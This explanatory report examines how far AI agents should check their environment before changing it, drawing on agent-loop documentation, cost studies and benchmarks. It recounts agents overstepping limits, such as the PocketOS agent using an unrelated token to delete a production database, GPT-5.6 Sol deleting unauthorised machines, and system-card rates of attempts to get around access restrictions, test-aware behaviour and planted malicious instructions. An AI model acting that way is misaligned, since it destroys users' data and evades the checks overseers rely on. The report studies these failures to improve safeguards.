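# How much an AI agent should check its environment before acting

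## What a check is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model takes in and produces text, and the tools let it read files, run commands, query a database, send an email or pay for an order. It can take dozens of these actions in a row while the person who asked for them does something else. Programmers use agents to fix and deploy software, and other agents handle office mail and calendars.

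Some of an agent's steps only inspect its environment, and others change it. If a user asks an agent to delete a file, the agent can open the file first or delete it straight away. Deleting it without looking is usually fine, since the user usually has the right file in mind. Occasionally it is the wrong file, no copy exists, and a quick look would have prevented the loss. But an agent that inspects everything before changing anything is slow and expensive, and its user may well stop using it. Agent developers disagree about how much an agent should check.

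### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, often called the harness, combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user without making another tool call.

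Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for the failing tests in a file to be fixed. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it sends the user a short reply. Only one of the five tool calls, the edit, is meant to change anything.

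An agent "knows" something about its surroundings when that information is in its context, the text that the harness sends to the model with each call. The context holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. If a fact about a server is not in the context, the model can only guess at it from its training. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) compares this to solving a Rubik's Cube through a screen that shows one face at a time. Even perfect reasoning about the visible face will not reveal the colours on the back.

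Information an agent has already seen can also go out of date or drop out of its context. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the harness adds a note when a file the agent read earlier has since changed on disk. Without the note, the old version would stay in the context with nothing to show that it was out of date. When a session nears the context's maximum size, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and early details, including instructions, can get lost.

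### Checks and writes

The idea that some actions serve mainly to find things out is older than language models. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing the video game Tetris. They called an action pragmatic if its primary function is to bring the player closer to a physical goal, and epistemic if it is to make the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

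Before dropping a piece, Tetris players sometimes slid it to the side wall and back, counting squares to check the column. They did this on only about 1% of drops, mostly long ones. An ordinary drop fell 13 to 16 squares on average, depending on the player's skill, while a drop after a trip to the wall fell 19 to 20. Players are more likely to misjudge the column from higher up, so they checked more when an error was more likely and they had more time to check. But height affects only the chance of an error, so the Tetris example leaves out how bad the error would be, which matters most when an agent can delete a company's data.

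In this report, a check is a read-only step that an agent takes to learn the state of its environment before it acts. A step that gathers information but also changes the environment, even briefly, doesn't count as a check. A write is an action that changes the environment, such as deleting, overwriting, sending or paying.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan describe three modes of epistemic action for language-model agents. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, for example by opening a record. It can transform evidence it already has, for example by sorting a long list by date. Or it can probe a system by acting on it to observe the response. Checks are almost all of the first kind. A probe may well be a write. For example, an engineer who cannot tell whether anything still uses a disk may disconnect it for an hour to see whether anyone complains.

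Probing matters because read-only steps can't reveal some facts. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in text games where they could find out that a box was locked only by trying to open it. GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, correctly answered 63% of the questions about where things were and 36% of those about hidden properties like this.

In practice, a builder can sort an agent's tools into classes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, use four. A pure tool computes something without touching any state, a read tool inspects state, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo. They distinguish the last two by an action's consequences rather than how it works. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts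 as destructive because the recipients have read it. ("Write", as defined above, covers both of these classes.) Their rules for the classes require the agent to read a state before changing it, and to propose a destructive action and wait for the user's confirmation. The agent should also not repeat a read unless a write has come in between, so the scheme requires checks but treats surplus ones as waste.

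The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has labels for a similar purpose. A tool's supplier can mark it as read-only or destructive, and an agent's software should treat an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these labels are hints. A tool marked read-only can still delete files, so an agent may do damage by using it for a check.

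### The old test volume

Suppose a small company rents servers from a cloud provider and keeps its data on storage volumes, which are disks that a customer can create, connect to one or more servers, and delete. A developer tells an agent, "Clear out the old test volume, we don't need it any more." The agent lists the volumes and finds one with "test" in its name. It has the credentials to delete the volume with one command. This example is invented, but an agent deleted data at the company PocketOS in a similar real case.

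The agent could delete the volume now. It could also look at any of five things first.

| What the agent looks at | What a reassuring result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment tag, a label such as "test" or "production" | The company has filed the volume under production | Someone set the tag wrongly or never updated it |
| Attached services | A running program would lose its disk on the spot | A job connects to the volume only at the end of the month |
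| Last write | Something is still storing data there | People still read the old data |
| Backups | The volume holds the only copy | The backup is incomplete, or nobody has ever tried to restore it |
| Documentation | The company has written down another use for the volume | A use exists that nobody wrote down |

Four of these checks help show whether the deletion is a mistake, and the fifth, looking at the backups, helps show how bad a mistake would be. None of the five can establish that this is the volume the developer had in mind, so the agent would have to ask the developer.

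### What a check costs

A check is worth making when its value of information, which is how much learning the result before deciding would improve the expected outcome, justifies the time and compute it takes. Reading a tag takes very little of either, but reading the documentation may take a significant amount.

The most obvious cost is in tokens, the fragments of words that models process and providers usually charge for. A tag is one line, but according to Anthropic a big file or a command with long output can use thousands of tokens in a single turn. The harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so a document that the agent reads early is included in every later prompt. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent over a conversation therefore grows quadratically. Prompt caching reuses computation from the previous call, so the model's own work grows only linearly.

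Checks also take time. Anthropic's kit for building agents can run several read-only tools at once, but it treats the general command-line tool as one that changes state, so it runs those calls one after another. An agent that inspects the volume from the command line has to finish each check before starting the next, unless it combines several into one command. If the developer has capped the number of turns, checks count toward the cap. Anthropic points out that a cap of two turns would have ended the test-fixing session above before the edit.

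Long reads also fill the context, so the harness has to summarise the session sooner, and the summary can omit an early instruction. Suppose the developer began with "leave anything the billing system uses alone". An agent that reads a long manual to learn how to delete safely could lose that instruction. Developers can partly avoid this by putting standing rules in a file Anthropic provides, whose content goes into every request.

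Looking can also be dangerous. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan note that additional observations can increase privacy and security exposure, and a document may contain instructions that an attacker has planted for an agent to find. In one of the three groups of tasks in *SABER*, a benchmark for coding agents (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the user's request is harmless, but the agent encounters malicious text in source files, build configurations or tool output while working.

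The last burden falls on the user, who has to answer when the agent asks. Users vary a lot in how much they mind. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation requests as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sealed-off environment where it can do little harm, while large companies want tools to carry more warnings.

### What a skipped check costs

Skipping a check usually does no harm. If a volume has "test" in its name and a developer calls it old, it is usually an old test volume. Agents can also complete tasks without knowing much about their environment. In the text games of Liu, Yuan and colleagues, the model GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easiest environments, yet it scored only about 52% overall on questions about its surroundings, and that score changed little with difficulty. Games differ from cloud servers, but the same gap between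 finishing a job and understanding the environment makes skipping checks look safe, because an agent that never checks can go a long time without a failure.

The harm from the exceptions depends on the stakes, meaning the size of the loss if a write turns out to be wrong, and on whether the write is reversible. A write is reversible if someone can easily undo its effects by a method known to work. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can go back to the earlier version. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot do the same for databases, outside services or deployments. An irreversible write may have no stakes, as when an agent deletes a scratch file that nobody will miss. Deleting a volume is reversible if a backup exists elsewhere and someone has restored from it. If nobody has tested the backup, the company will find out whether the deletion was reversible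 only when it needs the data.

The danger of a command depends on the environment it runs in. Hu and colleagues give the example of a database reset, which is routine in a development environment and catastrophic in production. *StateMirror* (2026), a paper on coding agents, formalizes this idea. It counts a call as hallucinated if any assumption the call rests on is false when tested against the state of the workspace just before the action, so the same call can be sound in one state and unsound in another.

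Deleting the test volume assumes that nothing else needs it. If it is a scratch volume, the deletion is harmless. But if someone once connected the live shop to the same volume to save money, the same command also deletes the customers' orders. Many false assumptions waste only a turn. For example, a command to open a file that doesn't exist returns an error, and the agent tries something else. The deletion, however, returns a success message whether or not the shop uses the volume.

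Labels on the tool do not separate the two cases, since a delete command is destructive in both, so someone has to check the environment. Hu and colleagues have a group of tasks that require this check. In these tasks, the request seems reasonable, but there is a warning in a README file, a code comment or a configuration file that the agent has to find.

### Four answers

One view is that an agent should check before every write, because a check takes little effort compared with the worst possible loss and nobody can be sure beforehand which write will cause it. The opposite view is that it should check as little as possible, because every check uses resources and most find no problem. A middle view is that checking should be in proportion to the possible loss, so the agent would check carefully before an irreversible deletion but not at all before an edit the user can undo with a keystroke.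 A fourth view is that a gate should decide instead of the agent. The gate can be a person, a program or a second model that can stop a write before it runs.

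## The case for checking before every change

Some developers and researchers want an agent to check before every write, because a needless check does far less harm than a disastrous write. If a check costs one cent and a wrong deletion costs $10,000, checking before every write breaks even when it prevents one such deletion per million writes.

An agent can't tell in advance which writes are dangerous. If it could, then on this arithmetic it could save money by checking only those. A write often goes wrong because the agent believes something false about its environment, and the same belief makes a check seem unnecessary. For example, an agent that is sure a volume holds only test data has no reason to look at what is on it. An agent that skips the check whenever a write seems safe will therefore skip many of the checks it needed, whereas a fixed rule to check every time doesn't depend on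 what the agent believes.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) defends accepting some wasted steps to avoid unnoticed damage. When a check wrongly stops an action, the agent wastes a step and can try again, but when an action quietly damages a file, the agent has no reason to try again. ACCORD, which checks every write, applies the same rule, as do Kovalenko and Redchych, who require an agent to read a state before changing it.

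### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers rely on.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It came across a login credential that didn't match what the system expected, and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

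To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, a delete command and the volume's ID. Railway didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the request deleted those too. The most recent backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

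On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

A single lookup would probably have prevented this. The request identified the volume only by an ID, a string of letters and digits that didn't show what the volume was for. If the agent had looked up the ID, it should have found a production service attached to the volume and new bookings still arriving. It could also have learned from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups, or asked Crane, who had never requested a deletion.

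But one obvious check, confirming only that backups existed, would have misled the agent. The recent backups existed until it deleted the volume, so finding them would have given it more reason to go ahead.

### What happened to the data

Accounts of the recovery differ, partly because people wrote them at different times. When Crane published the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab claims that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, and by this account the deletion only made the customer's own backups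 look unavailable.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss". That fits the first few days but not the later accounts. Crane's message confirms that data was recovered, but only Railway claims the recovery was complete.

The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one had the widest scope available. He admits, though, that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

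For an agent deciding whether to check, the deletion was effectively irreversible, even though the data was recovered. Nobody at PocketOS knew of a way to undo it, and recovery took about three days. Railway now lets customers undo this kind of deletion for 48 hours, so the same request would be much less dangerous today, even from an agent that checked nothing.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this as the agent admitting on the record which rules it broke. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also accepts this account, while The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises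 caution because some of the details come from the chatbot.

The Verge is right to be cautious. A model writes each reply from the text in its context. If Crane asked in the same session, that text included the delete request, the project's safety rules and a question from an upset user. Someone who had read only that text could have written a convincing confession without knowing what led the model to send the request.

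The session log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but Crane published only the request and the reply. No log could confirm the agent's claim that it "guessed", because that claim is about how the model arrived at the request.

An earlier case has the same weakness. In July 2025, an agent from the software-building platform Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later admitted to "panicking" when its queries came back empty. People often explain accidents this way, and a model trained on their writing can give the same explanation whether or not anything like panic occurred.

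Looking up the volume would have exposed the danger, whatever the agent's reason for not doing it, so the argument for checking doesn't rely on the confession.

### How often agents do this

PocketOS is one case, and it made the news because it was dramatic. OpenAI has published some rates in its system cards, the safety test reports it releases with new models. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, took unrequested actions more often than the previous model, GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

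One example comes from OpenAI's own staff. A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a provider's hardware. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It stopped programs running on them and force-deleted working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

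The PocketOS agent, by its own account, did not check first, but Sol did. Its search for the names failed, which should have been enough to stop it. A rule that only required checking before every write would not have saved these machines, because Sol checked and then deleted different machines from the ones it had searched for. The rule also has to cover what the agent should do when a check turns up a problem. Here, comparing the machines' names with those in the user's request would have been enough reason to refuse the deletion.

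OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It advises users to supervise the model, particularly in long sessions. After Sol's wider release, users accused it of deleting their files too. One of them had given it full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

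OpenAI also tests whether a model can finish a coding task without overwriting changes that the testers have planted. In the fuller July version of the card, Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.73. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautious instructions to prevent overwrites, and it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid them without those instructions.

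The next flagship did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, compares Astra with Sol on several tests.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, when instructions tell the model when to ask the user first | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
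| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The office tests are deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and files or records that are easy to confuse. Sol took no destructive actions in these tests when it was told to ask the user first. This supports the case for checking, since asking is one way to find out whether a change is correct.

The test in the third row is the closest to PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way past it. Most situations in that test have low stakes, but Astra still tried to get past the obstacle in about one run in five. In the coding simulation, it searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

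For that simulation, OpenAI took the openings of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 such flags and Sol 73. These counts include behaviour other than deletion. They may also understate Astra's misbehaviour, because its reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

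At Astra's rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six serious flags a day. But that is only about one task in 1,600, so a careful check in every task would nearly always find nothing.

### A verifier that runs every time

If a program can run each check in a few thousandths of a second, a check that finds nothing wastes little time. Althoubi built a verifier that inspects an agent's action just before it runs and either allows or refuses it. The verifier follows fixed rules, gives the same answer each time, and doesn't call a language model.

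Althoubi is mainly worried about errors that go unnoticed. When the verifier refuses an action or the action returns an error, the agent can try again, and Althoubi calls this a clean failure. In a silent failure, an action takes effect in the wrong place without any error. For example, someone might add a line near the top of a file after the agent has read it. If the agent then replaces lines 40 to 52 using the old numbering, it overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success. Undoing changes when an error appears doesn't help, because none appears. Tests can also miss the damage if they don't cover that part of the file.

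Silent failures are hard to count because nothing flags them. To identify them, Althoubi first produced the correct edited file for each of 640 edits to Python files, then wrote the edit instructions and shifted or reindented the original file. Any edit that took effect but produced a file that differed from the correct one counted as a silent failure.

The results depended heavily on how the edit identified its location. Edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after the code shifted by one line. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even when nothing had moved. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match never failed silently, because they didn't apply if the quoted text was missing.

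Exact matching rejects many edits that could have worked, so Althoubi also tested looser matching. Accepting a close match applied 98% of the disturbed edits correctly but put 2.3% in the wrong place. A stricter version, which rejects an edit whenever two places in the file look similar, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it correctly applied only 51% of the disturbed edits, so the agent would have to redo the rest.

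Agents can run programs by typing text instructions called shell commands. Althoubi's verifier checks whether a command is grammatical, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts the options used. In a test on 9,930 commands, it let through 4.2% of the wrong ones (its miss rate) and stopped 10.0% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). The grammar and program checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the options check, which looks for options in each program's help text and sometimes misses real ones. Once the files of options are ready, checking a command takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

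Althoubi cut the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by having the verifier ignore one ambiguous type of option. The miss rate couldn't have changed, because the benchmark contained no errors of that type. Althoubi also recommends that a deployed verifier block only commands that fail the grammar or program test, and just warn the agent about suspicious options.

The errors are also artificial, because Althoubi made the wrong commands by altering correct ones. The verifier was also run on a sample of real output from a Claude model, and all 42 commands and 9 edits were valid. So the study shows that the verifier catches these kinds of error with little overhead, but not how often agents make them.

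The bigger limitation, which Althoubi acknowledges, is that the verifier doesn't judge intent. It tests whether an action can run as written, and the PocketOS request could. The token was valid, the volume existed and Railway's system carried out the request as written. Sol's deletions would have passed too, since the machines it chose were real. This kind of check uses the fewest resources and is the easiest to justify before every write, but it would have missed both of the cases that make people want checks.

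The edit results suggest a way to make such errors easier to catch. A volume ID, like a line number, points to a place without showing whether it is the right one. Railway's system could have required the environment's name along with the ID. An agent that believed it was deleting something in staging would then have written "staging", and the request would have failed without deleting anything if the volume was registered under production. Althoubi recommends more generally that developers avoid actions that identify their target only by an opaque label.

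### When to stop checking

An agent can't verify everything before it acts, because the result of any check can itself be wrong. Before deleting the developer's old test volume, the agent reads the tag, which says "test". Someone may have set the tag years ago, so the agent looks up when it last changed. That change may have been a mistake, so the agent looks for the message requesting it. Checking the backups raises similar questions, and without a rule for when to stop, the agent never deletes the volume.

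People who favour checking every time can reply that they never asked for certainty. The first check is often worth far more than the fifth, and at PocketOS one lookup would probably have been enough. This is a good answer to the regress, but they still need to say which checks come first and when the agent has checked enough.

One solution is a fixed list of checks. Althoubi's verifier avoids a regress because it runs its tests and then decides. A developer can write down the list, and anyone can later see why an action went through. But the list can only catch problems its author thought of. A list that covered attached services would probably have saved the PocketOS database, while one that checked only whether backups existed would have allowed the deletion.

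Even if an agent follows a fixed list of checks, the environment can change between those checks and the write. Checking again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. An edit that quotes the code it replaces avoids most of this problem, because the tool looks for the quoted text when it makes the change.

The other solution is to stop when the next check would cost more than it is likely to save. This fits poorly with treating every write alike, because most writes are trivial. Suppose one file edit in a hundred is wrong, and undoing it takes ten cents' worth of the user's time. Even a perfect check would save an average of only a tenth of a cent per edit, so a one-cent check isn't worth making, though it was before a $10,000 deletion.

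Checks that take milliseconds and call no model are worth running before every write, even a trivial one. It is harder to defend making the agent spend an extra turn reading, or interrupt the user, before each edit it could easily undo. If the agent runs the fast checks every time but saves the slower or more disruptive ones for writes that could cause large losses, it no longer checks every write equally, and it needs a way to estimate the loss.

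## The case for checking less

Most changes an agent makes are harmless or easy to undo, so checking carefully before every edit mostly delays work that would have gone fine. Each check also adds text that the harness resends with every later model call, and an agent that keeps checking may run out of time before it changes anything. Instead, the agent can look until it knows enough to act, then act, and look again only if something goes wrong.

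The developers who hold this view object to agents searching for more context than a task needs, repeating checks that have already passed, and asking the user about steps the user could easily reverse. They still want agents to do some checking.

### What developers advise

Much of the advice to check less comes from OpenAI's prompting guides. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes GPT-5, a 2025 model, as very thorough in gathering context by default, and it includes sample instructions for restraining it. With these, developers can tell the agent to stop searching once it can name the exact content to change, and to "Prefer acting over more searching." For a tighter limit, they can cap the agent at two tool calls and let it answer "even if it might not be fully correct".

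This cap makes sense for a quick question. For the old test volume it would be dangerous, because reads and deletions count equally toward it, so the agent could use one call to list the volumes and the other to delete one. In the same guide, though, OpenAI recommends that an agent be quicker to ask the user before deleting a file or making a payment than before running a search.

OpenAI also reports that Cursor, the company behind the coding agent in the PocketOS case, tried GPT-5 with its existing instructions, which told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. Older models had needed these instructions, but on small tasks GPT-5 searched repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the wording and saw fewer unnecessary searches. This is a good reason not to make a model look up how a common programming library works, but it doesn't apply to the contents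 of a company's storage volume, which no model can know from its training.

Later guides put less emphasis on limiting searches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends using "the minimum evidence sufficient to answer correctly", but puts correctness ahead of saving tool calls. It lets the agent search again when a required fact, such as an owner, date or ID, is missing.

The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, mostly deals with questions and tests. OpenAI finds that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models and sometimes tests small changes too broadly. Its suggested instructions tell the agent to "bias towards action" and to carry on by itself unless a step is "clearly destructive or irreversible", and add that "You don't need user permission for reversible tasks, read-only actions, reviews or fixes". Once the required tests pass, the agent should repeat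 them only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. These instructions don't discourage the agent from reading before it writes.

The word "clearly" is the weak point, because an agent that believes a volume holds only discarded test data may not classify deleting it as clearly destructive. OpenAI also suggests telling the model not to add safety checklists "due to hypothetical risk", but every risk is hypothetical until the agent has looked. OpenAI wrote these instructions to correct habits it saw in Astra, but offers them as a starting point for the whole GPT-6 family. They could make a model that is less cautious than Astra too bold, so OpenAI advises developers to test them first.

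In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher argues more directly against checking before every change. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, and some of these files require the agent to read several documents before any edit. He considers this excessive for fixing a typo and warns that making the model read files before every edit will "burn context and slow work down". His view is closer than it sounds to that of Kovalenko and Redchych, who require a read before a change but treat unnecessary reads as waste.

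Provencher also suggests writing down facts that make some checks unnecessary. In his example, the developer tells the agent that the local tests use disposable data and cannot reach production, so it may run them and fix failures without asking each time. The agent can rely on the developer's check for as long as the note remains true.

### Acting first and repairing later

Acting is often the quickest way to find out whether an action is right. An agent that edits a function and runs the tests learns within seconds whether the edit works. If it doesn't, the agent can put the old code back and try something else. Reading more code beforehand might take longer and still miss the problem.

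In its GPT-5 instructions for agents that should work without interruption, OpenAI tells the agent not to ask the user to confirm an assumption, "as you can always adjust later". The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and tell the user afterwards what it assumed. Similarly, because users of Cursor's editor can accept or reject the agent's proposed edits, Cursor told GPT-5 to make them without first asking whether the plan was acceptable. The user still checks the work, but sees a finished edit instead of a description of one.

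The argument depends on the agent being able to adjust later. It can undo a file edit but not a sent email, and recovering a payment may depend on the recipient agreeing to return it.

Someone also has to notice the mistake. In the earlier example, where one file edit in a hundred was wrong and cost ten cents to undo, a one-cent check wasn't worth making. But suppose one in fifty of those wrong edits goes unnoticed and costs $100. The average cost per edit rises to about two cents, so a one-cent check that catches every wrong edit is worth making. This is why the silent failures that Althoubi counted are dangerous even in files that anyone could restore.

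Someone also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Railway allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. That is plenty of time if the live shop uses the volume, because the shop breaks immediately. If only a month-end job uses it, nobody may notice for weeks, which makes the deletion irreversible in practice. The agent would need to check which services use the volume to know which case applies.

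### What repeated checks cost

Weinberger and Hozez (*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, 2026) measured how instructions change the amount of work an agent does. They ran six open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 small coding tasks, for 4,644 valid runs in total. The agents worked in two harnesses, Claude Code and a lighter one called PI.DEV, and hidden tests determined whether they succeeded.

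To measure repeated checking, the researchers had another language model read the reasoning text from 2,801 runs and grade each run for redundant verification, which means establishing a settled fact again without new evidence. The judge wasn't told which instructions the agent had received, and it had to quote evidence for its findings. In one run, for example, GLM-5.2 decided to go through all the requirements again and reread the file after the tests had passed.

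| Redundant verification | Runs | Median cost compared with level 0 | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1,585 | 1.0 times | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.5 times | 8 |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.4 times | 9 |
| Level 3 or higher | 213 | 18 times | 15 |

The runs with the most redundant verification took three times as long as those with none but were no more successful. Success rates stayed between 86% and 97% throughout.

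The 18-fold difference probably overstates what the checks cost. The comparison mixes models and harnesses, and Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV on matched runs. Claude Code sends much longer standing instructions, takes more turns and runs tests more often. If many of the heavily rechecked runs used Claude Code, some of the difference comes from the harness. Difficult tasks could also add to the difference, since a struggling agent is likely to both spend more and check more. The judge's grades are also imperfect, and a different model's grades agreed only moderately with them on redundant verification.

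The experiments with wording are better evidence of cause and effect, because they gave agents the same task with and without an extra instruction. In one version, agents were told to be absolutely confident and to re-verify their change repeatedly until nothing could be wrong. This multiplied the amount of reasoning by 1.3 to 1.9, and all six open-weight models added a redundant verification and made more tool calls after the tests had passed. In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.6 reran a passing set of tests six times. Success didn't improve. The effect was larger for Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, where the same instruction roughly quadrupled output, although the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.4 to 8.6 times.

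These effects are large enough to matter but far smaller than 18-fold. In 94% of runs, the agent never reran tests that had already passed.

Another version told the agent to read every source file before editing anything, which is closer to a rule that it must check before every write. When the researchers retested this instruction on new tasks with two models, the increase in reasoning was weaker with one and absent with the other. However, instructions to explore had a much larger effect in Claude Code than in PI.DEV.

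More work could do little to improve the results on the small tasks, so Weinberger and Hozez also tried 25 harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. On these, they changed the model's effort setting, which affects both how much it thinks and how many steps it takes.

| Model | Solved at low effort | Solved at high effort | Solved at extra-high effort | Cost per solved task, low to extra-high |
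|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 | $1.76 to $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 | $0.75 to $3.62 |

Extra work helped Sonnet 5 up to a point but barely helped Opus 5. All six runs that timed out and all four that ended without changing the code were at the two higher settings. This supports the worry that an agent can keep working without finishing, but it doesn't show how much of the extra work was checking.

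### Rereading and retesting

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for waste in 1,200 runs on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran Claude Code with one model and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler harness, with three models. They defined each kind of waste by a rule that a program could check. For example, a read counted as wasteful if an earlier read had already returned all the same lines.

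| Behaviour | Share of tasks | Average share of a task's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading code the agent has already retrieved | 64–92% | 5.0–11.4% |
| Writing a script almost identical to an earlier one | 21–68% | 1.0–9.6% |
| Rerunning the same tests without changing the code | 50–83% | up to 5.4% |
| All three | 79–98% | 6.9–22.8% |

Claude Code wasted the least, at 6.9% of the cost, while Mini-SWE-Agent wasted between 21% and 23%. Many of the duplicate scripts are also checks, since they only print information about the running program.

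Some of the waste has a sensible cause. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the agent edits files through shell commands that can fail silently, so it rereads the file to check the edit. Claude Code's editing tool returns the updated code, so its agents seldom needed to do this. Half of the rereading in Claude Code happened because an agent had sent a second agent to explore the code and received only a summary, so it had to fetch the lines it needed. Agents also reran tests because the output had been cut off or because they didn't know how to run the project's tests properly. A tool that reports what it did would remove the need for such checks, while telling the agent to check less would leave the cause in place.

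The researchers then wrote seven general rules for the agents. Among other things, an agent should state what it expects to find before it reads, reuse what it already has, and rerun tests only after a code change or new evidence. On tasks the researchers had kept separate, the rules cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of eight combinations of agent and benchmark. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, apart from a drop of 1.5 percentage points in Claude Code. This is the strongest evidence that agents can do less of this work without solving fewer problems, though the rules also covered scripts and unproductive loops, so not all the savings came from fewer checks.

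Reading less doesn't always lower costs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also gave the agents a search tool that returns whole pieces of code along with their connections to the rest of the program. In Claude Code, the tool reduced rereading by more than 75%, yet costs rose by 8% on one benchmark and 12% on the other. Each search returned far more text than an ordinary read, and the main agent stopped handing exploration to a cheaper model.

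### Checking again at the end

Hu, Jiang and colleagues asked what happens when agents stop repeating themselves. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead made agents check more. They compared 17 ways of doing this across seven models, on selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

Eight of the 17 were completion gates. When the agent tries to finish, the harness reopens the work and has the agent look at it again. A completion gate stops the agent from declaring the task done, but it can't stop a write before it runs. The results below are averages over the seven models, and the cost includes any repairs.

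| When and how the work is checked | Change in tasks solved, Terminal-Bench | Change in tasks solved, SWE-bench | Cost compared with no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to check while the agent works | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gate that rejects the work | +2.1 to +6.0 points | +4.1 to +6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
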